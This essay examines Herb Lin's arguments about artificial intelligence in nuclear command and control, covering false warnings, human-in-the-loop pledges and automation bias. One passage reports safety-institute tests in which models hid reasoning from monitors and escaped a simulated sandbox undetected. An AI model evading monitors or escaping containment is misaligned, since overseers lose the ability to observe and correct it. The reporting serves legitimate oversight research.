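# Herb Lin on Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control

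## Herb Lin, nuclear command, and the places where AI could enter it

Nuclear command and control (NC2) consists of the people, procedures and policies by which a state decides on, directs and restrains the use of its nuclear weapons. Computers already help at every stage, from spotting a missile launch to sending an order to a submarine, and analysts now argue about which of those computers should run artificial intelligence. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, is among the less alarmed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) describes searching that February for recent publications on the subject. Excluding the US military's own writing, he found several hundred, and their mood was mostly negative. The count is rough because he used a chatbot. Lin thinks the worries have a basis but cover only a small part of what analysts should be discussing.

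Lin holds a doctorate in physics from MIT. According to Texas National Security Review's *Herbert S. Lin*, he worked on defense policy and arms control for the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990, then directed studies of information technology and public policy until 2014 at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. At Stanford, he belongs to the Center for International Security and Cooperation and the Hoover Institution. He also sits on the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a yearly public estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026), he served on the board from 2016 to 2025 and rejoined it in June 2026.

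### From hacked computers to trusted ones

His interest in AI grew out of earlier work on social media and hacking. In 2020 he co-edited *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a Hoover Institution volume on how online misinformation could contribute to conflict between nuclear powers. He and the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote one of its chapters, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, on the psychology of leaders who make decisions about nuclear weapons.

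In his 2021 book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin starts from the fact that every part of the US nuclear enterprise (his term for the warheads, delivery vehicles, platforms and command systems together) depends on computers, which gives an attacker many ways in. Each new function makes a system more complex, and complexity generally weakens security. Many systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on the conventional side can look like an attack on the nuclear one. Short decision times make these problems worse. In the Arms Control Association's 2021 slides on the book, also titled *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, he distinguishes two dangers: an enemy might disable weapons the United States meant to use, or the United States might misread an intrusion and escalate by mistake.

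In American University's *Book Review*, Anna Miskelley highlights two of Lin's remedies. One is to run old and new command systems side by side for a time so that operators can check one against the other. The other is to move away from launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. Miskelley notes that critics call an accidental launch very improbable and say that none of 32 US nuclear weapons accidents led to a detonation or a war. But those accidents involved the weapons themselves, so they are a poor guide to how leaders would respond to a corrupted warning.

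In most of the book's scenarios, somebody has tampered with a computer or seems to have. Lin's writing on AI adds a case with no intruder, in which a system runs as its builders intended and still misleads the people who rely on it. He set out his position in the June 2025 article in *Texas National Security Review* and presented it that November to Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, in the slides *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His most recent piece, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), returns to psychology and argues that present systems could help bring about a nuclear war by amplifying human weaknesses.

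### How a US launch order travels

Lin uses NC2 to mean people, processes and policies, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to mean the technical infrastructure under them (sensors, computers, communication links). Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, define NC3 more broadly, to include personnel and procedures. They cite an estimate that the United States alone has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of the American systems also serve conventional forces.

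In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) follows an order through the nuclear command system during an imagined first strike. Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign of attack, and ground radars would look for the same missiles. Commanders want both because two independent kinds of sensor are less likely to share an error. Officers assess the data in a first conference. If the warning still seems credible, they convene a missile attack conference over secure lines with the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces.

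The president alone can authorize a nuclear strike. A military aide always stays close by with a briefcase containing war plans and communications equipment. The president chooses an option and proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command center then sends a short encrypted order, called an emergency action message, by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and the rules require two people to act. Most US weapons also contain an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, which blocks arming until it receives a valid code.

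Lin points out that no known country lets its leader fire missiles directly by pressing a button. The decision goes down a chain of people, who must pass on a genuine order and stop a false one. AI could change what those people see and how fast they see it, long before anyone proposes to replace them.

### The five functions

In the Pugwash slides, Lin divides NC2 into five functions, and Saltini and colleagues list the same five. The last column below gives a use of AI that Lin mentions in one of his two 2025 texts.

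| Function | What it covers | Example | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Continuous control of nuclear forces in peace and crisis, including safety and security | Vetting the people who have access to weapons | Flagging items in personnel records for human review |
| Situation monitoring | Constant awareness of adversaries, world events and the readiness of one's own forces | Watching for missile launches | Combining data from many sensors |
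| Planning | Preparing and updating plans for nuclear operations | Working out a strike option before any crisis | Finding the best flight path for a cruise missile |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on using or moving weapons | The conference between the president and his advisers | Proposing courses of action |
| Force direction | Preparing, authenticating and sending out decisions to fire, stop or disable | The emergency action message | Shortening the time from message to launch |

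Lin wants analysts to judge AI one function at a time, because a program that sorts personnel files has little in common with one that advises a president under attack. He also expects the benefits to vary by function. He thinks the ability to integrate large volumes of mixed information could transform force management and situation monitoring, while a faster path from message to launch would bring a marginal gain at best. His optimism about situation monitoring is in some tension with the fact that a false alarm would come from that same function. Lin tempers this optimism in his slides by listing new errors that AI can introduce.

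### Machine learning as a way of programming

Lin mostly uses "AI" to mean machine learning, in which a computer fits numerical parameters to data and nobody writes out the rules. To build a program that recognizes missile launches in satellite images, for example, engineers first collect many images that people have labelled as showing a launch or not. In the training phase, the computer produces an answer for each image, measures how far the answer is from the label, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the parameters. In the second phase, inference, the program applies those parameters to an image it was not trained on and returns a result, often with a probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT go through the same two phases, mainly with text.

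Lin sees AI as still a way of programming a computer, and much of his argument rests on the premise that follows, that AI could go anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that already uses a computer. Hays's history partly supports this. American air defense used large computers to process radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s warning satellites could automatically recognize a missile's infrared signature. But Hays considers today's AI an entirely different order of change, and therefore much harder to judge. The two positions are compatible, because Lin's premise is about where AI can be put, not how well anyone can check it there. He concedes that people can in principle trace a conventional program from input to output but generally cannot do so with millions of trained parameters.

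Lin also insists that machine learning is fundamentally statistics. It finds correlations, which do not explain why something happened. He also claims that it can only reorganize what its data contain and cannot create new facts. This seems too strong as a broad claim, since a valid inference from known facts can reveal something nobody knew. But it holds in the narrower sense relevant to nuclear warning, because no program can detect an event that left no trace in any sensor or record it can access.

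### Between spell-check and the launch codes

Lin's range of uses runs from a spell-checker for email at Strategic Command, to which nobody objects, to giving ChatGPT the launch codes. Public debate tends to dwell on the launch codes, but Lin calls that case a misleading caricature because nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch. Most serious proposals fall in between, such as software that predicts when a missile part will fail, combines sensor data, or offers commanders a choice of actions during a war.

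Lin argues that many applications in this middle ground are either benign or strengthen human control over the weapons, and that a narrow set is foolish, possibly catastrophic, and to be avoided at all costs. The first claim is easy to accept for office software and maintenance. It is harder to assess whether the dangerous set is narrow. Lin himself adds a third category, applications that nobody yet knows enough about to sort, and if many of those turned out to be dangerous, the set would not be narrow. The number of applications also doesn't measure risk, because one bad use in the warning system could outweigh a hundred good ones in the maintenance depot. Lin's case-by-case method still holds up despite these doubts, since a blanket verdict for or against "AI in nuclear command" lumps together uses that need separate answers.

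### A state's own AI and its adversary's

Lin's Pugwash talk is about what he calls operational risk, the danger that a state creates through its own use of AI. This is separate from the danger of an adversary's AI, which might disrupt the command system, feed leaders disinformation, or threaten the weapons themselves.

His main example of the adversary problem is the missile submarine. These submarines are small and the oceans are very large, so an attacker who cannot find them must expect them to survive a first strike and retaliate. That expectation is a large part of why a first strike looks pointless. If an adversary could locate them by combining AI with advanced sensors, it could hope to destroy them along with everything else, and in a crisis it would have more reason to try. The country that owns the submarines would be no safer from this if it had kept AI out of its own command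 system. Lin presents the scenario as a conditional and does not predict when such tracking might work. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which he co-wrote, makes a similarly cautious claim of "some additional risk" to even the most survivable forces.

The distinction matters because a government can restrain its own engineers immediately but needs the adversary's consent for restraint on the other side. But a state's own AI can also create nuclear risks from outside NC2. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, the side that lost them could interpret the attack as strategic, and a rule that covered only NC2 would not have prevented it.

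### What is public about the US modernization

The United States is replacing much of its Cold War NC3, including analog equipment, with digital systems, and officials have said publicly that they want those systems to include AI. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Saltini and colleagues note that the command's annual statement to Congress had never before included a section devoted to AI and NC3. Hays reports that Congress had already declared, in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order.

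It is less clear how far the work has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration has begun, and they cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the government's nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. Those agreements cover research tasks and model evaluation. They show that AI companies have entered the wider nuclear enterprise, but they are weak evidence about warning or launch systems. Hays describes projects closer to those systems. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and the Air Force is building an AI-based battle management network, though it has not formally brought that network into nuclear operations. In mid-2025 Lin wrote that the public did not know how any country used AI for any specific NC2 purpose, and nothing in Hays's account,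 published in January 2026, contradicts him.

Hays describes a less visible way AI could enter nuclear command, through the merging of satellite data. The present warning satellites have passed a formal nuclear certification, a rigorous test that they will do exactly what their designers intended. The newer networks of many cheaper satellites have not been certified, but their data may contribute to nuclear warning, and AI is a natural tool for combining it with data from the certified satellites. Hays asks how much weight the uncertified data should carry, and finds that deployment is going ahead before such questions are answered. The directives that govern certification are classified.

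## False warnings, opaque systems and the minutes available to decide

If software blends certified and uncertified satellite data into a single picture, Lin thinks an officer may have no way of noticing when the picture is wrong. Nobody can check the software by reading its trained parameters, and the correlations it has found may be accidental. For example, if every launch in the training images happened under a clear sky, the program could come to rely on the clear sky, and a high score on similar images would not reveal this.

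The remaining check is to compare the output with the facts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin repeats the adage "garbage in, garbage out" and adds that people can recognize the garbage coming out only if they have some ground truth to test it against. A prediction that a missile part will fail can be tested within months, but a report of an attack is tested only when the warheads arrive or fail to arrive. A state that launches on warning has acted by then, so its warning system could be wrong without anyone knowing in time.

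In the Pugwash slides, Lin gives what he calls the cynic's view, that "AI is what you call something that doesn't quite work." It works most of the time, but nobody understands very well how it works or can predict when it will fail. People often can't tell when it has failed, and if they can, they don't know why or how to repair it. Lin would still use AI where those characteristics are acceptable, and he thinks they often are. Warning is a poor use for it partly because machine learning returns probabilities, and someone has to explain to a president how uncertain the number is, and also how uncertain anyone should be that the system suits the situation at all.

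Earlier in 2026, such an error led US forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report said the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays CNN's account, based on four anonymous sources, that an analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and that the military called off the operation when officials found out. The report evidently looked sound enough to act on until somebody checked it, and there was time to check because ships move slowly.

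### The training tape of November 1979

Lin's main example is a false alarm that didn't involve AI. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack, and the same picture appeared at other American command centers. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat, and interceptor aircraft took off. Officers also checked the warning satellites and radars directly, and none had detected a missile. Within minutes they concluded there was no attack. Somebody had loaded a training tape with a simulated attack into a computer running the live warning system.

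Lin claims that an AI assigned to integrate all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have judged the attack real. He reasons that a realistic training tape by definition contains all the sensor data expected in a real attack. In the slides, Lin calls this the "test tape" problem and says AI cannot fix it, because only information from outside the NC2 system could show that the data came from a tape.

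The way the officers exposed the error counts partly against Lin's claim. The decisive evidence came from satellites and radars, which belong to the warning system but are separate from the computer with the tape. An AI that drew its data only from that computer would have had no other evidence. An AI connected directly to each sensor would have received data that conflicted with the computer's, which software can easily flag. Lin's claim is therefore right about a program that depends on the computer with the tape, but too strong about programs in general. The claim would also hold for an AI with direct sensor access if someone fed the simulation in at the sensors themselves, because only an outside fact, such as the exercise schedule, could then reveal the error.

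The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, is seeking AI that merges satellite imagery, radar and classified reports on space and missile threats. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has responses due in September 2026 and requires every output to include a confidence score and a record of where the data came from. Such records are a sensible defense against mistaking simulated data for real data, as long as simulated data carry a label that no later step can remove. The solicitation does not describe a nuclear warning system, but if command centers came to rely on a single fused picture like this, officers could lose the habit of checking each sensor separately, or even the means to do so.

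### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. Lin does not make this argument, and the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a real attack comes on one day in 100 years, or 36,500 days. The detector raises an alarm on 99.9% of attack days and, by mistake, on 0.1% of quiet days. Over the century it will produce about one true alarm and 36 false ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any particular alarm is real:

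P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

= (0.999 × 1/36,500) / (0.999 × 1/36,500 + 0.001 × 36,499/36,500) ≈ 0.027

About 97% of the alarms are false. The result moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.7% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 21% |
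| Two such sensors with independent errors, and an alarm only if both agree | 96% |
| The same two sensors, plus a shared fault on one day in 10,000 | 21% |
| One sensor, in a crisis where the chance of attack is 1 in 100 each day | 91% |
| The same crisis, with false alarms on one day in 10 | 9% |

Adding a second independent sensor helps far more here than improving the first tenfold, which is why commanders want both satellites and radars. A rare fault that affects both sensors at once, as the training tape in effect did, removes most of that benefit. Software that merges the sensors' data before any person sees it is a shared component, so its mistakes belong in the fourth row.

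The last two rows show opposing effects of a crisis. An alarm deserves more belief, but the detector may also make more mistakes. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, fears the second effect. In a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he pointed out that nobody has training data for a nuclear war. Operators could come to trust a warning system that performed well through years of peace, and it could then fail under conditions missing from its training data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise treats the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to safe use.

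The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so engineers have examples from which a program can learn to detect a launch, but they have none of a nuclear attack. Agahi (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, arguing that AI may be good at detecting launches but still lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a threat.

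Lin expects that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster or produce more false indications of attack. Agahi gives examples of how it could help. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, or detect odd readings that point to a broken sensor. That last use looks the most valuable, since technical failures caused several past false alarms. None of these programs would have recognized a good training tape by examining the missiles on it, because the simulated missiles would have had the right speeds and signatures.

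### Where the minutes go

An intercontinental missile reaches its target in half an hour at most, as Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, noted when she argued against Scharre in the same debate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Officers must verify the strike and the president must weigh a response within that window, so the president gets what the other steps leave over:

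time to decide = flight time − detection − assessment and conference − sending the order and getting the missiles away

To illustrate with round numbers, if each of the three deductions is five minutes, a 30-minute missile flight leaves the president 15 minutes to decide, and a 15-minute flight leaves no time.

Mineiro argues that AI can give the president more time to decide by reducing the time officers spend working out what is happening, since computers can classify objects and calculate flight paths faster than people. Lin expects only a marginal gain, because physics constrains warning and attack assessment. Satellites cannot see a launch until the engine lights, and analyzing the data does not slow the missile.

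The disagreement is about which part of the assessment takes the most time. DIU wants data displayed within five seconds of its arrival, with a goal of two. Saving those three seconds hardly matters when a missile's flight lasts half an hour. People take longer to confer and check, and in 1979 officers found the error while doing so. An AI that gave the president several more minutes would probably do so by replacing some of that checking. This would be worthwhile only if the software were more reliable than the checks it replaced, which is hard to establish because the software is opaque. The saved minutes might also be wasted. Slovic and Lin warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

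New weapons may shorten the window further. AI Frontiers says that boost-glide hypersonic weapons reduce it to less than ten minutes. They are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they maneuver around sensors, and defenders detect them later. The figure is probably too pessimistic for a country with infrared satellites, which can detect the heat of the rocket that lifts the glider. The defender would still lose early confirmation by radar and a good idea of where the weapon is heading.

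### Silo missiles and launch on warning

The minutes available to decide matter most to a state that plans to launch on warning. Missiles in silos cannot move, and an adversary knows where they are, so a president who waits for proof of an attack may lose them. Fear of that loss could lead a president to launch on a false alarm and start a war. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate.

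Lin concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can assess the risk of AI in nuclear command without considering a nation's nuclear posture. A state that gave up the forces a first strike could destroy would have no need to launch on warning, so a false warning of attack would be less dangerous. He declines to say whether the United States should scrap its silo missiles and cites them only to show that force structure changes the risk.

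The point is strong because it separates how often a program errs from how much harm its errors do. The same software error could be fatal to a state that must respond within ten minutes but only alarming to one that can wait for an explosion. But getting rid of the silos would not remove all the pressure. Even a state with all its weapons at sea would worry that an attack could kill the president or cut his communications before he gave any order. Supporters of silo missiles also argue that several hundred hardened targets force an enemy to mount an attack too large to mistake for anything else. Neither reply refutes Lin's argument, which requires only that posture affect the risk.

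### What stronger models change

Lin's slides describe machine learning as "statistical not smart", which is now outdated as a description of what AI can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, measured how difficult a mathematics problem these models can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Scharre's remark that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" is also hard to defend as a general claim.

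Better reasoning could have helped in 1979. A capable system might have asked whether a massive attack with no preceding crisis was more likely than a mistake with a tape. Lin's "almost certainly" assumes a system that would not ask. But reasoning cannot supply missing evidence. If a tape reproduces exactly what the sensors would report in an attack, the data are equally probable under both explanations, and Bayes' theorem leaves the odds where they started:

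P(attack | data) / P(tape | data) = P(attack) / P(tape)

A highly capable system is then in the same position as a crude one until someone gives them another source of information. Lin's premise about ground truth depends on access to information, so stronger models do not refute it.

The premise that AI systems are opaque depends on the state of research. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, have recovered parts of the calculations inside language models, but they are far from being able to certify a whole system that way. Many recent models also write out their reasoning steps before answering, and a person or another program can read them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

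AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything leaves little for a monitor to read. 凤凰网科技 also reports that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

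In another test, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of trials in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

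AISI tested general-purpose models, and a program that classifies heat signatures writes no reasoning, so the results apply mainly to assistants that might summarize intelligence for officers or propose courses of action. Lin's premise has grown stronger for those assistants since he wrote, because the models have become both more capable and harder to read.

### False confidence from outside the nuclear system

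Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven, is more worried than Lin. He thinks the broad agreement that AI must never launch a weapon obscures a harder problem, false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. A flawed model's error can spread to other systems and grow, and Shanahan stresses that this can begin in conventional sensors or intelligence tools with no formal place in nuclear command. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He grants that AI could improve early warning and weapon safety, but thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

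Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit a 2024 article in which they argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

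Taken alone, that is reassuring about launch and warning systems. It is less reassuring if Shanahan is right, because he expects errors to reach a president through intelligence analysis and planning, among other routes. The evidence for his view is still thin, since an influence that nobody notices leaves few records. The Chinese ship is one case that did come to light. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), the analyst who used the chatbot was at US Special Operations Command, which has no part in nuclear warning.

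## What keeping a human in the loop requires

Governments usually answer worries about AI in nuclear command by promising that a person will stay in charge. Lin finds these promises useful but incomplete, because they don't specify what that person will do or what information they will have.

### What the governments promised

All five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty have affirmed some form of human control, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The main commitments differ in how much of the process they cover.

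| Commitment | Key wording | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever use it makes of AI | Political control, left undefined |
| France, Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on nuclear use | Information and execution |
| United States, October 2022 | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Information and execution |
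| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | Information and execution, in looser terms |

The Trump administration has kept the American promise but shortened its wording. General Cotton still spoke of "all actions critical" to the president's decisions in March 2025, but the version the administration sent to the treaty's 2026 review conference omits those words. The old text called for a person at every critical step, whereas an official could argue that the new one requires only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president's decisions and another somewhere in the process of executing them. The drafter may only have been abbreviating, and the Arms Control Association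 treats the new version as a reaffirmation.

The United States has been less willing to write the promise into international texts. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) notes that the original 2023 draft of a US-led declaration on military AI included the nuclear commitment, but the current version does not. In late 2025, the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against a United Nations resolution demanding human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Voting against the resolution does not cancel a national promise, and the resolution went further than the promises do because it covered the systems themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* finds it unclear whether the United States or China has taken any steps in line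 with the Biden-Xi statement.

### A chain with one person at the end

Lin imagines a command chain with no people in it until the last step. Software processes satellite and radar data, assesses the attack, and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, and the leader then decides. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that this arrangement technically keeps a human in the loop, or in political control, but is "hardly reassuring", because the leader can base the decision only on the system's own output.

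The chain clearly satisfies the Biden-Xi wording and probably the British wording. It is harder to say that it meets the American and French commitments, because they cover the actions that inform a decision, and no person takes part in those actions in Lin's chain. His example is therefore weaker against the 2022 American text than he suggests. But he also notes that nobody has settled which functions count as "the loop". It plainly includes the decision to launch, but may or may not include the assessment of early-warning data, or recommendations about targets and military operations.

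The Pentagon's 2012 definition puts a human in the loop of a weapon if an operator must select and authorize specific targets. A human is "on the loop" if he can stop an automated action but need not approve it. These distinctions suit a drone and its operator, but they don't help decide where a president's information should come from. Shanahan describes a nuclear decision as the end of a process that runs through many interdependent systems, so any boundary around the loop will be somewhat arbitrary. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped to analyze vast streams of data. He did not tie this to nuclear warning, but a narrow definition of the loop would leave out this sort of work.

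A short calculation, which is not Lin's, shows how much depends on the leader having a source of his own. Let e be the share of recommendations to retaliate that are wrong, d the chance that the leader rejects a wrong one, and f the chance that he rejects a right one. Then

share of approved recommendations that are wrong = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

A leader who knows only what the system tells him cannot distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones, so he rejects both at the same rate, and the share of wrong recommendations among those he approves stays the same. Suppose that the leader must approve or reject every recommendation, and that 10% of them are wrong. If he rejects 30% of all recommendations out of general caution, 10% of those he approves are still wrong. If a separate source of information lets him reject 80% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones,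 about 2% of those he approves are wrong.

Lin's chain is an extreme case, since real leaders usually have other ways to check a report. A president knows whether there is a crisis and can ask an adviser whether the report makes sense. But a system moves closer to Lin's chain whenever software takes over another check whose result used to reach the leader separately.

### Control and judgment

Lin asks what the person in the loop must be able to do, as well as how far the loop extends. He prefers two phrases from the debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". He thinks they direct attention to the person's actual role, even without firm definitions.

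"Meaningful human control" is a stricter requirement than "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does more to rule out the arrangement that worries Lin. He takes the first phrase from a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who ask for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time to intervene, and someone who is accountable. The leader at the end of the automated chain lacks this kind of control, since he cannot see how the system reached its conclusion or test it against anything else. The second phrase comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. With missiles a few minutes away, an official could call a hurried approval appropriate because there was no time for anything better.

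It is also harder to get states to accept meaningful human control over nuclear use. Pakistan supports the principle, but Russia opposes the term in international agreements on military AI because international law does not clearly define it. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions among the major nuclear states and no active talks about how to apply the principle. Lin is probably right that the vaguer terms improve discussion among analysts, but as commitments they let each government decide whether it has met them.

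### How readily people defer

Lin's other reason for doubting the leader in his example is automation bias, the tendency to defer unduly to a computer. Some of the best evidence for it comes from outside the nuclear field. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants made a first choice, received advice attributed to a human or to an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge of it were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

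*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) studied a task closer to a decision about using force. Participants looked at images of possible targets, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire in a simulation. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed themselves, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

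Neither study tested officers in a warning center, and no participant faced real consequences. The random advice is still a good test of Lin's worry, because participants gave up correct judgments for advice that carried no information. Horowitz and Kahn's results offer some hope that training would help the officers who run a system every day. It is less clear that training would help a president, who may know only enough about AI to be impressed by it.

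Too much distrust is also dangerous. Operators who have seen many false alarms may dismiss a real one, and the low-knowledge participants in the aircraft study leaned slightly toward distrust. A useful safeguard therefore has to help people tell good advice from bad, which a general instruction to be skeptical would not do.

### What Petrov had to go on

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person overruling a warning system. On September 26, 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet warning center when a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

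In Matthew Gault's 2025 Wired article *Nuclear Experts Say Mixing AI and Nuclear Weapons Is Inevitable*, Lin draws on Petrov's story to ask how a human is supposed to know that the machine is wrong. People often cite the story as proof that a human in the loop works. Petrov was right, but he was far from certain, and a command system cannot count on every duty officer to make the same guess.

All of his reasons came from outside the satellite report. He knew something about strategy, he knew the system was immature, and he knew what the radar had detected. An automated chain could remove some of that information. If software had already merged the radar and satellite data, he would have had no separate radar report to consult. He could still have reasoned about strategy, but that worked only because the false attack looked odd. The 1979 training tape showed a large attack, so an officer who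 relied only on reasoning about strategy would have believed it.

Petrov's case therefore supports human involvement if the officer has evidence that does not pass through the software, knows how the system fails, and is allowed to doubt it. A promise that an officer will be present does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### Numbers without feeling

Even a leader who has good information and enough time may judge badly. In their 2020 chapter, Slovic and Lin distinguish fast thinking, based on intuition and gut feeling, from slow thinking, based on analysis and deliberation. Fast thinking works well enough in daily life but badly for decisions about nuclear war, because feelings do not add or multiply. If every noncombatant life has equal value, the value of protecting lives should rise in proportion to their number, and perhaps faster when a whole people could die. Psychologists find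 that the value most people feel rises steeply with the first life and then flattens, an effect called psychic numbing, so that 88 deaths feel much the same as 87. Sometimes concern even falls as the number grows.

Slovic and Lin see the same pattern in war planning. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of how the expected death toll of the American nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. Planners had replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs against much the same targets, and nobody had newly decided that so many more people needed to die. Slovic and Lin also describe a 1981 proposal by the negotiation expert Roger Fisher to implant the launch code near a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one person before killing millions. One objection was that this might stop the president from ever responding.

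In October 2026, Slovic and Lin added evidence from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a major city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. In one group, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, while 27.6% of a separate group supported one that would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both options side by side, support for the deadlier strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable by comparison. The effect on support for the smaller strike seems modest, since about 35% chose it in the comparison, up from 31.6% when it was presented alone. The participants were also members of the public answering a hypothetical question, whereas a president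 would have advisers and far more at stake.

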